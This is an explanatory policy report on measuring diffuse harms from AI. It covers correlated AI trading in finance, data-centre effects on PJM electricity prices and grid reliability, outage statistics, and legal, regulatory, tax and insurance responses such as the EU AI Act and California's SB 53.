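The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025. In the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), most respondents reported collecting data on how widely firms use AI, but few collected any on whether AI makes firms trade alike. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. The FSB suggests several indicators, all with gaps:

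| Question | Indicator | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How much do firms rely on outside suppliers? | Share of AI applications that third parties provide | Firms disagree on how to classify an outside model they have modified |
| How far would one provider's failure spread? | Number of critical services and major institutions that depend on it | Firms usually judge for themselves what is critical |
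| Could firms switch? | Cost and performance of competing services | Competing services may run on the same cloud |
| Might firms trade alike? | Number of firms using each popular model or data source | Different models can make the same mistakes |

The FSB calls the last indicator a proxy because direct indicators, such as stress-test results or a measure of how AI models interact, were not available. It also found little empirical evidence so far that AI-driven correlation affects market outcomes.

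British data on suppliers go back furthest. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that outside suppliers provided a third of AI uses. The three largest suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported and 44% of the model providers. In the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only 24% of firms claimed to understand the third-party systems deeply, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances.

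The one-third figure covers all uses of AI, but the 53% figure covers only the most important systems, so comparing them does not establish a rise. About 100 firms completed the full 2026 survey, so small changes may also reflect which firms answered.

In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. Those shares add up to 168%, so at least 34% of firms must have used two or more of the three. A second supplier helps in an outage, but it protects less against bad decisions if both suppliers' models tend to be wrong about the same borrowers.

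British authorities can supervise a supplier directly if the Treasury designates it as a critical third party. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament in April that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers and was still gathering evidence (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She also wrote that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk, but that the risk could grow quickly.

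### Would AI traders all sell at once?

In June 2026 Breeden warned that AI agents could cause a "market meltdown" if they all reacted to the same signal in the same way, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). The arithmetic is the same as for lenders that share a model. Ten funds that each have a 20% chance of selling on a given day would all sell together on one day in five if they all followed the same model, but almost never if they decided independently.

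Few firms give AI that much control today. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents who completed the full 2026 survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than one in ten firms expected agents to execute trades within the next year.

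There is also evidence that AI traders copy each other less than people do. The preliminary paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. Each trader receives private information about an asset and can see what earlier traders did. Traders herd when they ignore their own information and follow the others. The AI agents herded less often than the human participants had.

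This result addresses only part of Breeden's concern. Traders who never copy each other can still sell at the same time if they all read the same news and interpret it the same way. The traders in the experiments had separate information, but funds that use the same model and data supplier may not. A market of AI traders could therefore have less herding than a human one and still be more prone to sudden falls.

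ChatGPT outages make it possible to study the chatbot's effect on real markets, because they cut off many investors at once for reasons usually unrelated to share prices. In a working paper cited by the FSB, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) found links between these outages and trading volume, the variance of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors use ChatGPT to affect trading, but not that it makes them trade alike.

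The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, is testing the question more directly with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank. *Project Logos* (2026) simulates a financial market in which language models manage portfolios. BIS plans to look for the causes of correlated behaviour and see whether it amplifies stress. It also plans to compare the models with a baseline of simpler agents that follow fixed rules, since a simulated market can crash without language models too.

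## How much strain does AI put on electricity grids and other infrastructure?

AI can strain infrastructure in three ways. Data centres can raise the price that other customers pay for electricity, and they can make the supply less reliable. People and utilities can also come to depend on AI services that then fail. The evidence on price is the strongest, because some grid operators hold auctions that an analyst can rerun without the data centres' demand.

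### Why a little extra demand can raise everyone's price

PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, serves about 66 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It runs a market for electricity and also holds auctions for capacity, which is a commitment to be available when the grid needs power. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, normally about three years ahead, and adds a reserve. It then accepts offers, starting with the cheapest, until it has enough capacity, and pays every accepted plant the price of the last offer it needs.

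Suppose a region's existing plants offer 100 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at $50 per megawatt (MW) per day or less, and the next plant would charge $300. If the region needs 100 GW, customers pay $1.8 billion a year. If it needs 101 GW, every plant gets $300 and customers pay $11.1 billion. The extra gigawatt accounts for only $0.1 billion of the increase. The rest goes to the existing plants for the same capacity as before.

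Prices in real auctions change less abruptly because PJM buys somewhat less as the price rises, but they have still jumped. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), the price rose from $28.92 per MW per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. The three auctions since then all ended at or near $330, and the total cost has risen from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion.

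Most of that increase is a transfer from customers to the owners of power plants, so it is a loss to customers but not to society as a whole. High prices should also attract new plants, but so far they have attracted few. In the latest auction, new plants and upgrades supplied 525 MW, less than 0.4% of the capacity PJM bought. PJM held that auction only 23 months before the capacity was due, which left little time to build.

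### The auctions without data centres

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, has estimated what each auction would have cost without data centres. The figures below come from its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) and from the trade publications RTO Insider and Utility Dive.

| Year beginning in June | Total, $ billion | Due to data centres, $ billion | Share of total |
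|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 63% |
| 2026 | 16.1 | 7.3 | 45% |
| 2027 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 2028 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 38% |
| All four | 63.6 | 29.4 | 46% |

The monitor also describes the $7.3 billion for 2026 as an increase of 82.1%. Both percentages are correct: 82.1% is the increase over the $8.9 billion that capacity would have cost without data centres, and 45% is the share of the total cost with them included.

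Monitoring Analytics (2026) told PJM's members that data centres did not cause all of the increase in capacity costs. Capacity for 2027 cost $14.2 billion more than capacity for 2024, over twice what the monitor attributes to data centres. A comparison with earlier years would therefore give a much larger estimate of data centres' effect on costs.

Data centres' share in the table can fall even if they are putting no less pressure on the grid, because prices have been capped since the auction for 2026. The auction for 2027 would have cost $26.3 billion without the cap, 60% more than it did. Once the price reaches the cap, extra demand leads to a shortage instead of a higher price. Prices also have a floor, which was $175 in the latest auction. At that price the same capacity would have cost $8.8 billion, so an estimate that keeps both limits could attribute at most about $7.6 billion to data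 centres, however many there were.

Other customers pay only part of the $29.4 billion. Existing data centres pay for capacity too, and PJM points out that suppliers with their own plants or long-term contracts are not exposed to the auction price. But the figure leaves out any effect of data centres on the price of electricity itself or on the cost of power lines.

### Paying for data centres that may never exist

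About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres for 2027 came from forecasts of data centres that had not been built, Utility Dive reported in January. Customers owe this money even if the data centres never open. According to RTO Insider, most requests to connect to the grid may never lead to a working site, and developers can ask several utilities for power before choosing one.

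Later events support that doubt. PJM had planned a one-off "backstop" auction to buy the capacity that its main auctions had failed to secure. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale power markets, approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). Bidding under a revised plan would open on 1 March 2027 (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026, *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart*). By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads so far that the purchase could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, according to analysts at the bank Jefferies (cited in Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

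The monitor wants data centres to bear this risk. Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) would have PJM remove forecast data-centre load from its next main auctions. New data centres would sign 15-year contracts with new power plants, either directly or through a separate auction. When power was short, PJM could cut off any that had not signed one. If a data centre never opened, the two parties to the contract would bear the loss. In November the monitor and state advocates for electricity customers asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

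### Is the auction to blame?

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM's own modelling for much of the cost. They work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, which rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They argue that PJM underestimates the capacity of its existing plants by about 4 GW, because it ignores the extra power they produce in cold air and the repairs that have made them more reliable in winter. By their estimate, better modelling would have saved customers $6.7 billion for 2025 and $4.9 billion for 2026. SemiAnalysis sells access to its version, so it has an interest in finding fault with PJM's.

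PJM's auction for 2025 cost $14.7 billion. The monitor attributes $9.3 billion of that to data centres, and SemiAnalysis attributes $6.7 billion to modelling errors. These estimates add up to $16.0 billion, more than the total, but both could be right. If supply is barely short of demand, removing either the data centres or the errors could lower the price, so the estimates overlap, as they did for the two website crawlers described earlier.

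Boswall and colleagues also object that PJM pays old plants the same high price it must offer to attract new ones. With separate auctions for new and existing plants, an extra gigawatt of demand would raise other customers' costs much less. The estimated harm therefore depends on the market's rules as well as on the data centres, and regulators could reduce the harm by changing either.

Another weakness of rerunning an auction is that it normally assumes sellers would have made the same offers. If prices had stayed low for years, some old plants would have closed, and the price would eventually have risen even without data centres. The estimate for any one auction is therefore more reliable than the total for all four.

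### From the auction to the bill

Capacity is only part of the cost of electricity. In the first seven months of 2026, data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to capacity costs, or 9% of PJM's wholesale price, according to Utility Dive (2026). A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $105 more per year if its supplier passed on the full amount.

The wholesale price rose by $37 per megawatt-hour from the same months of 2025. Based on the monitor's figures for the first half of the year, electricity accounts for about three-fifths of the increase and capacity for about a third. Data centres probably contributed to the electricity part too, since they use electricity, but fuel prices also matter. In 2025, fuel and similar costs made up 58.5% of the increase in PJM's electricity price.

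A large new customer can also lower other people's bills. Suppose a network costs $1 billion a year to run and delivers 10 million megawatt-hours, for an average cost of $100 per megawatt-hour. A data centre that uses another 2 million megawatt-hours and needs $100 million a year of new equipment would lower the average to $92. If it needed $300 million, the average would rise to $108. New demand spreads fixed costs over more sales when power lines and plants have spare capacity, but when they are full, everyone has to help pay for expensive additions.

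PJM is in the second position, but it may not be typical. Canary Media reports that in most US regions, bills are rising because of volatile gas prices and the cost of repairing and expanding grids, and data centres are not yet directly raising costs. Scaling PJM's $29.4 billion up to the whole country would therefore be a mistake.

None of these estimates isolates AI. The monitor counts every data centre, including those that store photographs or stream films. Knowing AI's share of their electricity use would not be enough to work out its share of the cost. Suppose the extra gigawatt in the first example was all for data centres and half of it was for AI. Removing either half alone would leave demand at 100.5 GW and the price at $300, saving customers $0.05 billion. Removing both halves would save them $9.2 billion, and an analyst would need one of the allocation rules described earlier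 to divide that sum between AI and the other uses.

### How reliable is the supply?

PJM aims for a loss of load expectation of one day in ten years, meaning that supply falls short of demand on an average of 0.1 days a year. It calculates that this requires a reserve of 20% above peak demand. Its latest auction secured 14.4%, which left it 6,831 MW short of its target. PJM says it may still be able to serve everyone, but with smaller reserves and more risk.

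Data centres are part of the reason for the shortfall. PJM attributed a similar shortfall in the previous auction to a surge in data-centre load and problems in global supply chains. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, cites a PJM forecast that peak summer demand will grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 222 GW in 2036, largely because of data centres. It adds that obstacles outside the market are slowing the construction of new plants. But the shortfall is measured against forecast demand, and most of it could disappear if data-centre load falls as far below the forecast as utilities now suggest.

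The one-day-in-ten-years standard covers how often shortages happen but not how bad they are. Expected unserved energy, the amount of electricity that customers want but can't get in an average year, also accounts for severity. Suppose two grids each run short once a decade. One cuts off 100 MW for an hour, and the other cuts off 5,000 MW for ten hours. Both meet the standard, but expected unserved energy is 10 megawatt-hours a year on the first grid and 5,000 on the second.

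To estimate AI's effect on unserved energy, an analyst would calculate it with and without AI's load, as the monitor does for prices. The difference would depend on when AI uses power. A data centre that reduced its use during the few hours of the year when supply was tightest might add almost nothing to unserved energy, even if it ran at full power the rest of the time.

### When data centres disconnect together

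Data centres can also endanger a grid by suddenly using less power. Power plants have to match demand from second to second. If a lot of demand vanishes, the plants briefly produce too much, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. A large enough rise can damage equipment or cause other machines to disconnect. Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a big power plant, but not for the loss of so many customers at once.

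The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated such an event in the eastern United States. According to its *Incident Review*, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024. Automatic controls at each end of the line kept trying to reconnect it, so the voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

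Data centres protect their computers from dips in voltage by switching to batteries, and usually return to the grid within moments. But if there are three dips within about a minute, some move to backup power and stay there until somebody reconnects them by hand. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at once and did not return for hours. The total drop in demand was about 1,500 MW.

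The loss was spread across many sites. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a presentation for NERC, lists about 60 separate points where data centres drew power, which lost between 2 and 85 MW each. Any one of them could have disconnected almost unnoticed, and each data centre was following a sensible rule for protecting its equipment. The danger came from many data centres in one area using similar rules.

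The harm in this case was slight. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and voltage at 7% above normal, and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting equipment that supports it. Still, NERC compared the event to a large nuclear plant starting up without warning in its 2025 report on grid reliability. It also said that current models do not represent such loads accurately.

A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, a mechanical failure took a line in Northern Virginia out of service, and 2,970 MW of data-centre load disconnected. The loss of load raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centres to disconnect another 1,099 MW. Demand across PJM fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. It was the largest event of this kind that PJM has recorded.

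When the first group of data centres cut their demand, the disturbance drove a second group off the grid. A damage function that assigned the same harm to every megawatt would miss this knock-on effect, which could be worse on a grid with more data centres or fewer plants able to respond. This time PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, well inside the 30 that NERC allows, and reported no significant effect on reliability. These events are evidence of a growing risk, but other customers have so far lost little from them.

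Much of this risk may be avoidable without reducing computing. When the line failed in July 2026, its protective equipment worked correctly, and the chair of PJM's operating committee said the data centres "are too sensitive" to changes in voltage. Wind and solar farms once disconnected too easily for a similar reason, and in 2019 PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for keeping them connected through brief disturbances.

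As of August, NERC's standards did not cover data centres. Six days before the event, FERC had ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding rules for them by the end of 2026. PJM expects no requirement to stay connected through such disturbances before 2027. Those rules will rightly apply to every large computing load, because a grid reacts the same way whether a site is training a language model or mining cryptocurrency.

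### Water on the hottest days

Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water, and they need the most on hot days, when other customers also use the most. Annual totals don't show this peak. Suppose a town can supply 20 million litres a day, and its existing customers use 10 million on an average day and 18 million on the hottest. A new data centre that averages 1 million litres a day would raise average demand to only 11 million. But if it needs 3 million on the hottest day, demand that day would reach 21 million, 1 million more than the town can supply.

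An assessor needs a data centre's highest daily water use and the local supply on the same day, because annual use and use per prompt don't show whether the site strains the supply on its peak day. A data centre can use less water by cooling with air, but this usually takes more electricity, and the extra demand comes on hot afternoons, when the grid may be near its limit.

### Relying on AI to run other things

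Infrastructure also increasingly depends on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is becoming essential to managing energy grids, transport and communications, and that AI itself needs power, water and telecommunications. A power cut could therefore stop the AI service that engineers were using to restore the power.

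Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace workers, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse a mistake. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which exposed them to attacks they are still struggling to contain. They write that a bank's faulty model might send a customer a needless fraud alert, whereas a utility's faulty control system could cut off electricity or water. They want safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive. The mechanism is plausible and the warning reasonable, but they do not measure how dependent utilities have become on AI.

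To measure dependence on AI, one has to distinguish it from the ordinary loss of a useful tool. Suppose ten people run a control room, and an AI system lets them do the work of fifteen. If the system fails for a day and they go back to doing the work of ten, they lose only that day's gain. But if the utility has meanwhile cut the staff to four, the same failure leaves the control room worse off than it was before AI. The second situation makes infrastructure more fragile, and that fragility can grow for years without appearing in outage records.

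### What outage reports can show

Data on AI outages come mainly from users. The internet-testing company Ookla analysed 3.72 million US user reports of service problems, submitted to the website Downdetector over 471 days from January 2025 to April 2026. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla found 51 "high-signal disruption days" across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in the first quarter of 2026, compared with six a year earlier. Ookla counts each service separately, so a date on which two services had such disruptions counts as two days.

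A day counts as high-signal if a service gets more than ten times its median number of daily reports over the whole period, so a growing service can exceed the threshold without becoming less reliable. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 high-signal days, but it had received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, when more people started using it. Those quiet months, about 195 of the 471 days, lowered its median. If the median was 40 reports, for example, the threshold would be 400, and a service that had grown enough to receive 450 reports on an ordinary day would exceed it every day.

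The other three services had a combined 12 high-signal days in early 2026, up from at most six a year earlier. These numbers are small, but the comparison suggests that much of the headline increase reflects Claude's growth. Some of Claude's 39 high-signal days were probably real outages, but the count alone can't separate those from the effect of growth.

The measure has the opposite problem for a service that was already popular. ChatGPT had four of the five days with the most reports, including one with about 68,000, yet only two high-signal days in early 2026. Its median was already high, so only a very large outage counted. A high-signal day for a small service may affect far fewer people than an unremarkable day for ChatGPT.

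User reports are good evidence of when many people noticed a problem at once, but weaker evidence of its cause, since a failure at a cloud company can look like a failure of the AI service that runs on it. Ookla's data include major incidents at Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses in October 2025. User reports are also poor evidence of how long an outage lasted or what work it stopped. They may miss the failure of an AI model inside a utility's software, because the engineers would probably call their supplier rather than report the problem on Downdetector.

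Dividing the number of failed requests in a company's own logs by the total number of requests would give a failure rate that does not rise merely because more people use the service. Measuring the harm would also require knowing what users could do without the service. A utility could test this by switching off its AI tools during a planned exercise and recording how much of the work its staff completed by hand.

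## Can law and prices reach harms that have no identifiable victim?

Courts mostly deal with harm through the people who have suffered it. To sue in a US federal court, a claimant needs a concrete injury of their own, evidence that the defendant caused it, and a remedy the court can order. Harm spread across many people can still meet these requirements. In the RealPage case, each renter alleged a small overcharge, and a class action, in which a few claimants sue for everyone in the same position, combined their claims. But a reader of an encyclopedia that is slowly losing its editors has no injury to bring to court, and would struggle to show which company's chatbot had drawn the editors away.

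### Suing on the public's behalf

Public authorities can sometimes sue when individuals cannot. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares, such as the use of a road or river. If someone blocks a highway, a driver who crashes into the obstruction can sue, but drivers who merely lose time usually can't, because a private claimant must have suffered a different kind of injury from everyone else's. A city or state can sue without any injury of its own and ask the court to make the defendant remove the nuisance or pay for its removal.

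In California, ten cities and counties used public nuisance law against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. In 2017 a state appeals court agreed that three of the companies must pay into a fund for inspecting houses and making them safe, although nobody had shown whose paint was in which house. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. Rhode Island's highest court had rejected a similar case in 2008, because the companies no longer controlled the paint by the time it harmed children.

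The Rhode Island defence would probably not help an AI company that runs its own crawler or chatbot, but it might help one whose model people have downloaded. It would be harder to show that a public right is at stake. Courts have long recognised public rights to use roads and to have clean water, but they would probably not recognise a right to a well-edited encyclopedia. Nuisance, like market-share liability, can spare a claimant from matching each company to each victim, but it still requires attribution, because an authority must show that the defendant contributed substantially to the harm.

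### What EU law counts as a systemic risk

Regulators can act before anyone sues. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the act's definitions, limits the term to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

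This definition doesn't require an individual victim, but it excludes many harms because it covers only those linked to advanced capabilities. For example, a cheap old model can write worthless bug reports, and a crawler can overload a website without using a model. A flaw that spreads from one leading model to thousands of products fits the definition much better. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, applying it to effects on jobs and human autonomy.

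The act separately defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes the causal test looser than the one CSET uses to classify AI harm. But something still has to go wrong, and a chatbot that works as intended while drawing readers away from Wikipedia causes no incident. Even a large disturbance might not qualify. When data centres disconnected together in July 2026, PJM recovered within minutes. A similar event in Europe would not be irreversible and would be hard to call a malfunction of an AI system.

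The definitions also mention harm to "the collective interests of individuals", but only as part of a "widespread infringement", which requires a breach of EU law and effects in several member states. This definition therefore also leaves out the combined effect of many lawful systems, the gap that Sweden's National Board of Trade described.

### What the Code of Practice requires

Companies can use a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), to show that they comply with the act. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company must add safeguards and, as CSET explains, repeat the process until they are.

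Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other risks, starting from a list of broad types. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the examples include major accidents, threats to critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes. Damage to a shared system can therefore enter the assessment, but only if the company itself identifies it as a systemic risk.

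The procedure is not well suited to finding such damage. Each company assesses the risks from its own model, so nobody has to add up the effects of all of them. The code suggests incident databases as one source of evidence, but these mostly miss slow harms. But it also suggests market analyses and forecasts of general trends, requires monitoring after release, and endorses precaution where data are too poor for a complete assessment. A company that wanted to study its effect on an online commons would find support in these provisions.

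Reporting duties focus mainly on sudden events. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The office can now demand access to advanced models, but the unit that evaluates them had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

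Other parts of the act will apply later than planned. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, where shared models could shut the same people out everywhere, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavy burden on companies to delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight. The Commission must also publish its assessment of whether the codes of practice are adequate.

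### Lessons from online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has required similar assessments for longer. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks to elections, public debate, public health and mental well-being. They must do this even if no incident has occurred, and an independent auditor checks whether they have complied.

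The first reports came out in late 2024. A coalition of civil society groups reviewed them in March 2025 and found that platforms focused on what users post rather than their own design, such as how they choose which posts to show. The platforms also published too little data for outsiders to check whether their safeguards worked.

Suppose a platform reports deleting 10 million harmful posts, up from 5 million the year before. It may have become better at finding them, or users may have posted twice as many. The number measures the platform's response, not the harm. To show that its safeguards worked, the platform would have to estimate how many people saw harmful posts and how many would have seen them without the safeguards. AI companies could repeat this mistake by reporting how many requests their models refused.

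The act also puts the duty on whoever runs the platform. Wikipedia has enough users to be covered, so the Wikimedia Foundation has to assess the risks the site poses to society, while companies that crawl Wikipedia have no matching duty to assess the risks they pose to it.

### California's threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful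 human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

Such a threshold is easier to apply than a reference to society as a whole, but it leaves out almost every diffuse harm measured so far. PJM's market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of capacity costs for 2028 to data centres, more than six times the threshold. None of it would count, because higher bills are not damage to property, an auction is not an incident, and no model did any of the listed things. Ten million unrelated losses of $200 would total $2 billion but would not count either, because no single incident connects them. The loss of a volunteer project's reviewers might never be assigned a dollar value.

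The threshold makes sense for a law about disasters. But a developer could comply fully without ever measuring its effect on a shared system.

### Charging for the harm to others

A government can tax a harmful activity without identifying a victim. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax activities whose costs fall partly on other people. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) applies the idea to AI. Ideally, a corrective tax equals the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others.

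Suppose a company gains $20, after paying its bills, from using one more megawatt-hour of electricity, and this costs other people $30. Without a tax, the company uses the electricity and society loses $10. A tax of $30 would make that use unprofitable, so the company would forgo it. If another use would gain the company $50, it goes ahead and pays the tax, and society is $20 better off.

A corrective tax can add up to more than the damage actually done. In the queue of 95 bug reports a month described earlier, one extra report delays the others by 3.8 report-months in total. If senders were charged for that delay on each of the 15 AI-written reports, and all 15 kept coming, they would pay for 57 report-months, but removing all 15 would save the remaining reports only 12. The marginal charge is right for deciding whether to send one more report, but a court that used it to calculate compensation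 would award nearly five times the harm the 15 reports caused.

The tax would also apply to reports people write without AI, since those hold up the queue just as long. Nobody would have to find out who had used AI. Faivre and Cen similarly note that a tax meant to limit data centres' use of electricity and water could cover all data centres, while a tax on AI alone would require separating AI from the centres' other work.

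### Which AI harms could governments tax?

Faivre and Cen consider several harms, and the measurement problems differ:

| Harm | Possible tax | What is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Strain on power and water supplies | A charge per kilowatt-hour or litre used at data centres | AI's share of the use; local harm, which depends on spare capacity and water stress |
| Emissions and hardware waste | Environmental taxes, where existing ones leave a gap | AI's share of damage that varies with location, energy source and supply chain |
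| Lost jobs and payroll taxes | A tax on AI services or on unusually high profits | Whether AI replaced workers or made them more productive |
| False or unreliable content | A tax on large developers' excess profits | Which outputs or platforms caused a loss |
| Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | A tax on large developers' excess profits | The probability and size of events that have not happened |
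| Loss of privacy; discrimination | Possibly none | Who was affected, and the value of what they lost |

AI's use of shared systems is metered only for electricity and water. A tax on excess profits could raise money from developers whose models produce false content, but it would do little to correct the harm because it would not make false content more expensive to produce than accurate content.

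Even for electricity, the choice of what to tax matters. A charge on each token, the small piece of text that a model reads or writes, would miss the power used for training. A tax on rented computing would reach training too, but large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres. Taxing the electricity itself would cover all these uses. A uniform rate would still be wrong in most places because the harm depends on location. A litre of water, for example, does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one.

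Faivre and Cen also count rising utility bills as an external cost of AI, but most of the increase in PJM's capacity costs was a transfer to power plant owners. A corrective tax equal to the whole increase would therefore be too high, and would stop some uses of electricity that are worth more than they cost society. The government might still tax data centres to compensate households. Faivre and Cen treat redistribution, like paying for regulators, as a purpose of taxation separate from correcting external costs.

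### Ohio's tariff and Virginia's tax

Ohio's tariff requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A utility has to build lines and substations before a data centre opens, and if the data centre then uses less power than it asked for, the utility may recover the cost from other customers.

Suppose a utility spends $200 million on equipment that will last 40 years for a data centre that has contracted for 100 MW. Ignoring interest, this costs $5 million a year. If the data centre uses only 40 MW and pays in proportion to its use, it contributes $2 million a year and other customers pay $3 million. Under the tariff, it pays for 85 MW, or $4.25 million, and the others pay $0.75 million. But if it closes after 12 years, $140 million will remain unpaid, and other customers may have to cover it unless a new user takes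 over the equipment.

The tariff also gives developers a reason not to ask for power they may never need. AEP Ohio, the utility it applies to, reported that data centres' requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW after regulators approved the tariff in 2025. That matters beyond Ohio's power lines because inflated forecasts also lead PJM to buy more capacity. The fall doesn't show how many of the lost projects were speculative, since some developers may have taken real ones to other states.

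Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on data centres' electricity consumption, apparently the first of its kind in the United States. Taxing use rewards more efficient chips and models, which a charge on reserved capacity does not do directly. But under such a tax, a data centre that reserved 100 MW and used none of it would owe nothing. It also gives data centres no special reason to cut demand in the few hours when the grid is closest to its limit, unless the rate changes with the time of day.

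### Asking insurers to price disasters

Insurance can put a price on harm before it happens, but insurers normally base that price on past losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are do not yet exist in the form insurers need.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that insurers estimate losses from imaginary AI disasters instead. The US Treasury already does this for terrorism. Each year it describes an attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider, with service restored within a week. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017,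 and more than 90% typically respond. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that an AI version would build expertise, reveal weaknesses that companies could fix early, and discourage wild claims, because underwriters would have to put numbers on them. They accept that an AI disaster might be global or set off others, which would make it much harder to model than a bomb in one city. The estimates could also share errors if hundreds of insurers relied on the same tool, such as the one the risk analytics firm Moody's is developing, and adding up their answers would not cancel those errors out.

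The method suits some harms to shared systems better than others. Insurers could estimate their losses if an AI provider used by thousands of businesses failed for a week, because those businesses hold policies. No policy pays out when an encyclopedia slowly loses contributors, so even a perfect survey of insurers would record that loss as zero. The method also produces only an estimate, so developers would have no new reason to change their behaviour unless someone used it to set premiums or a tax.

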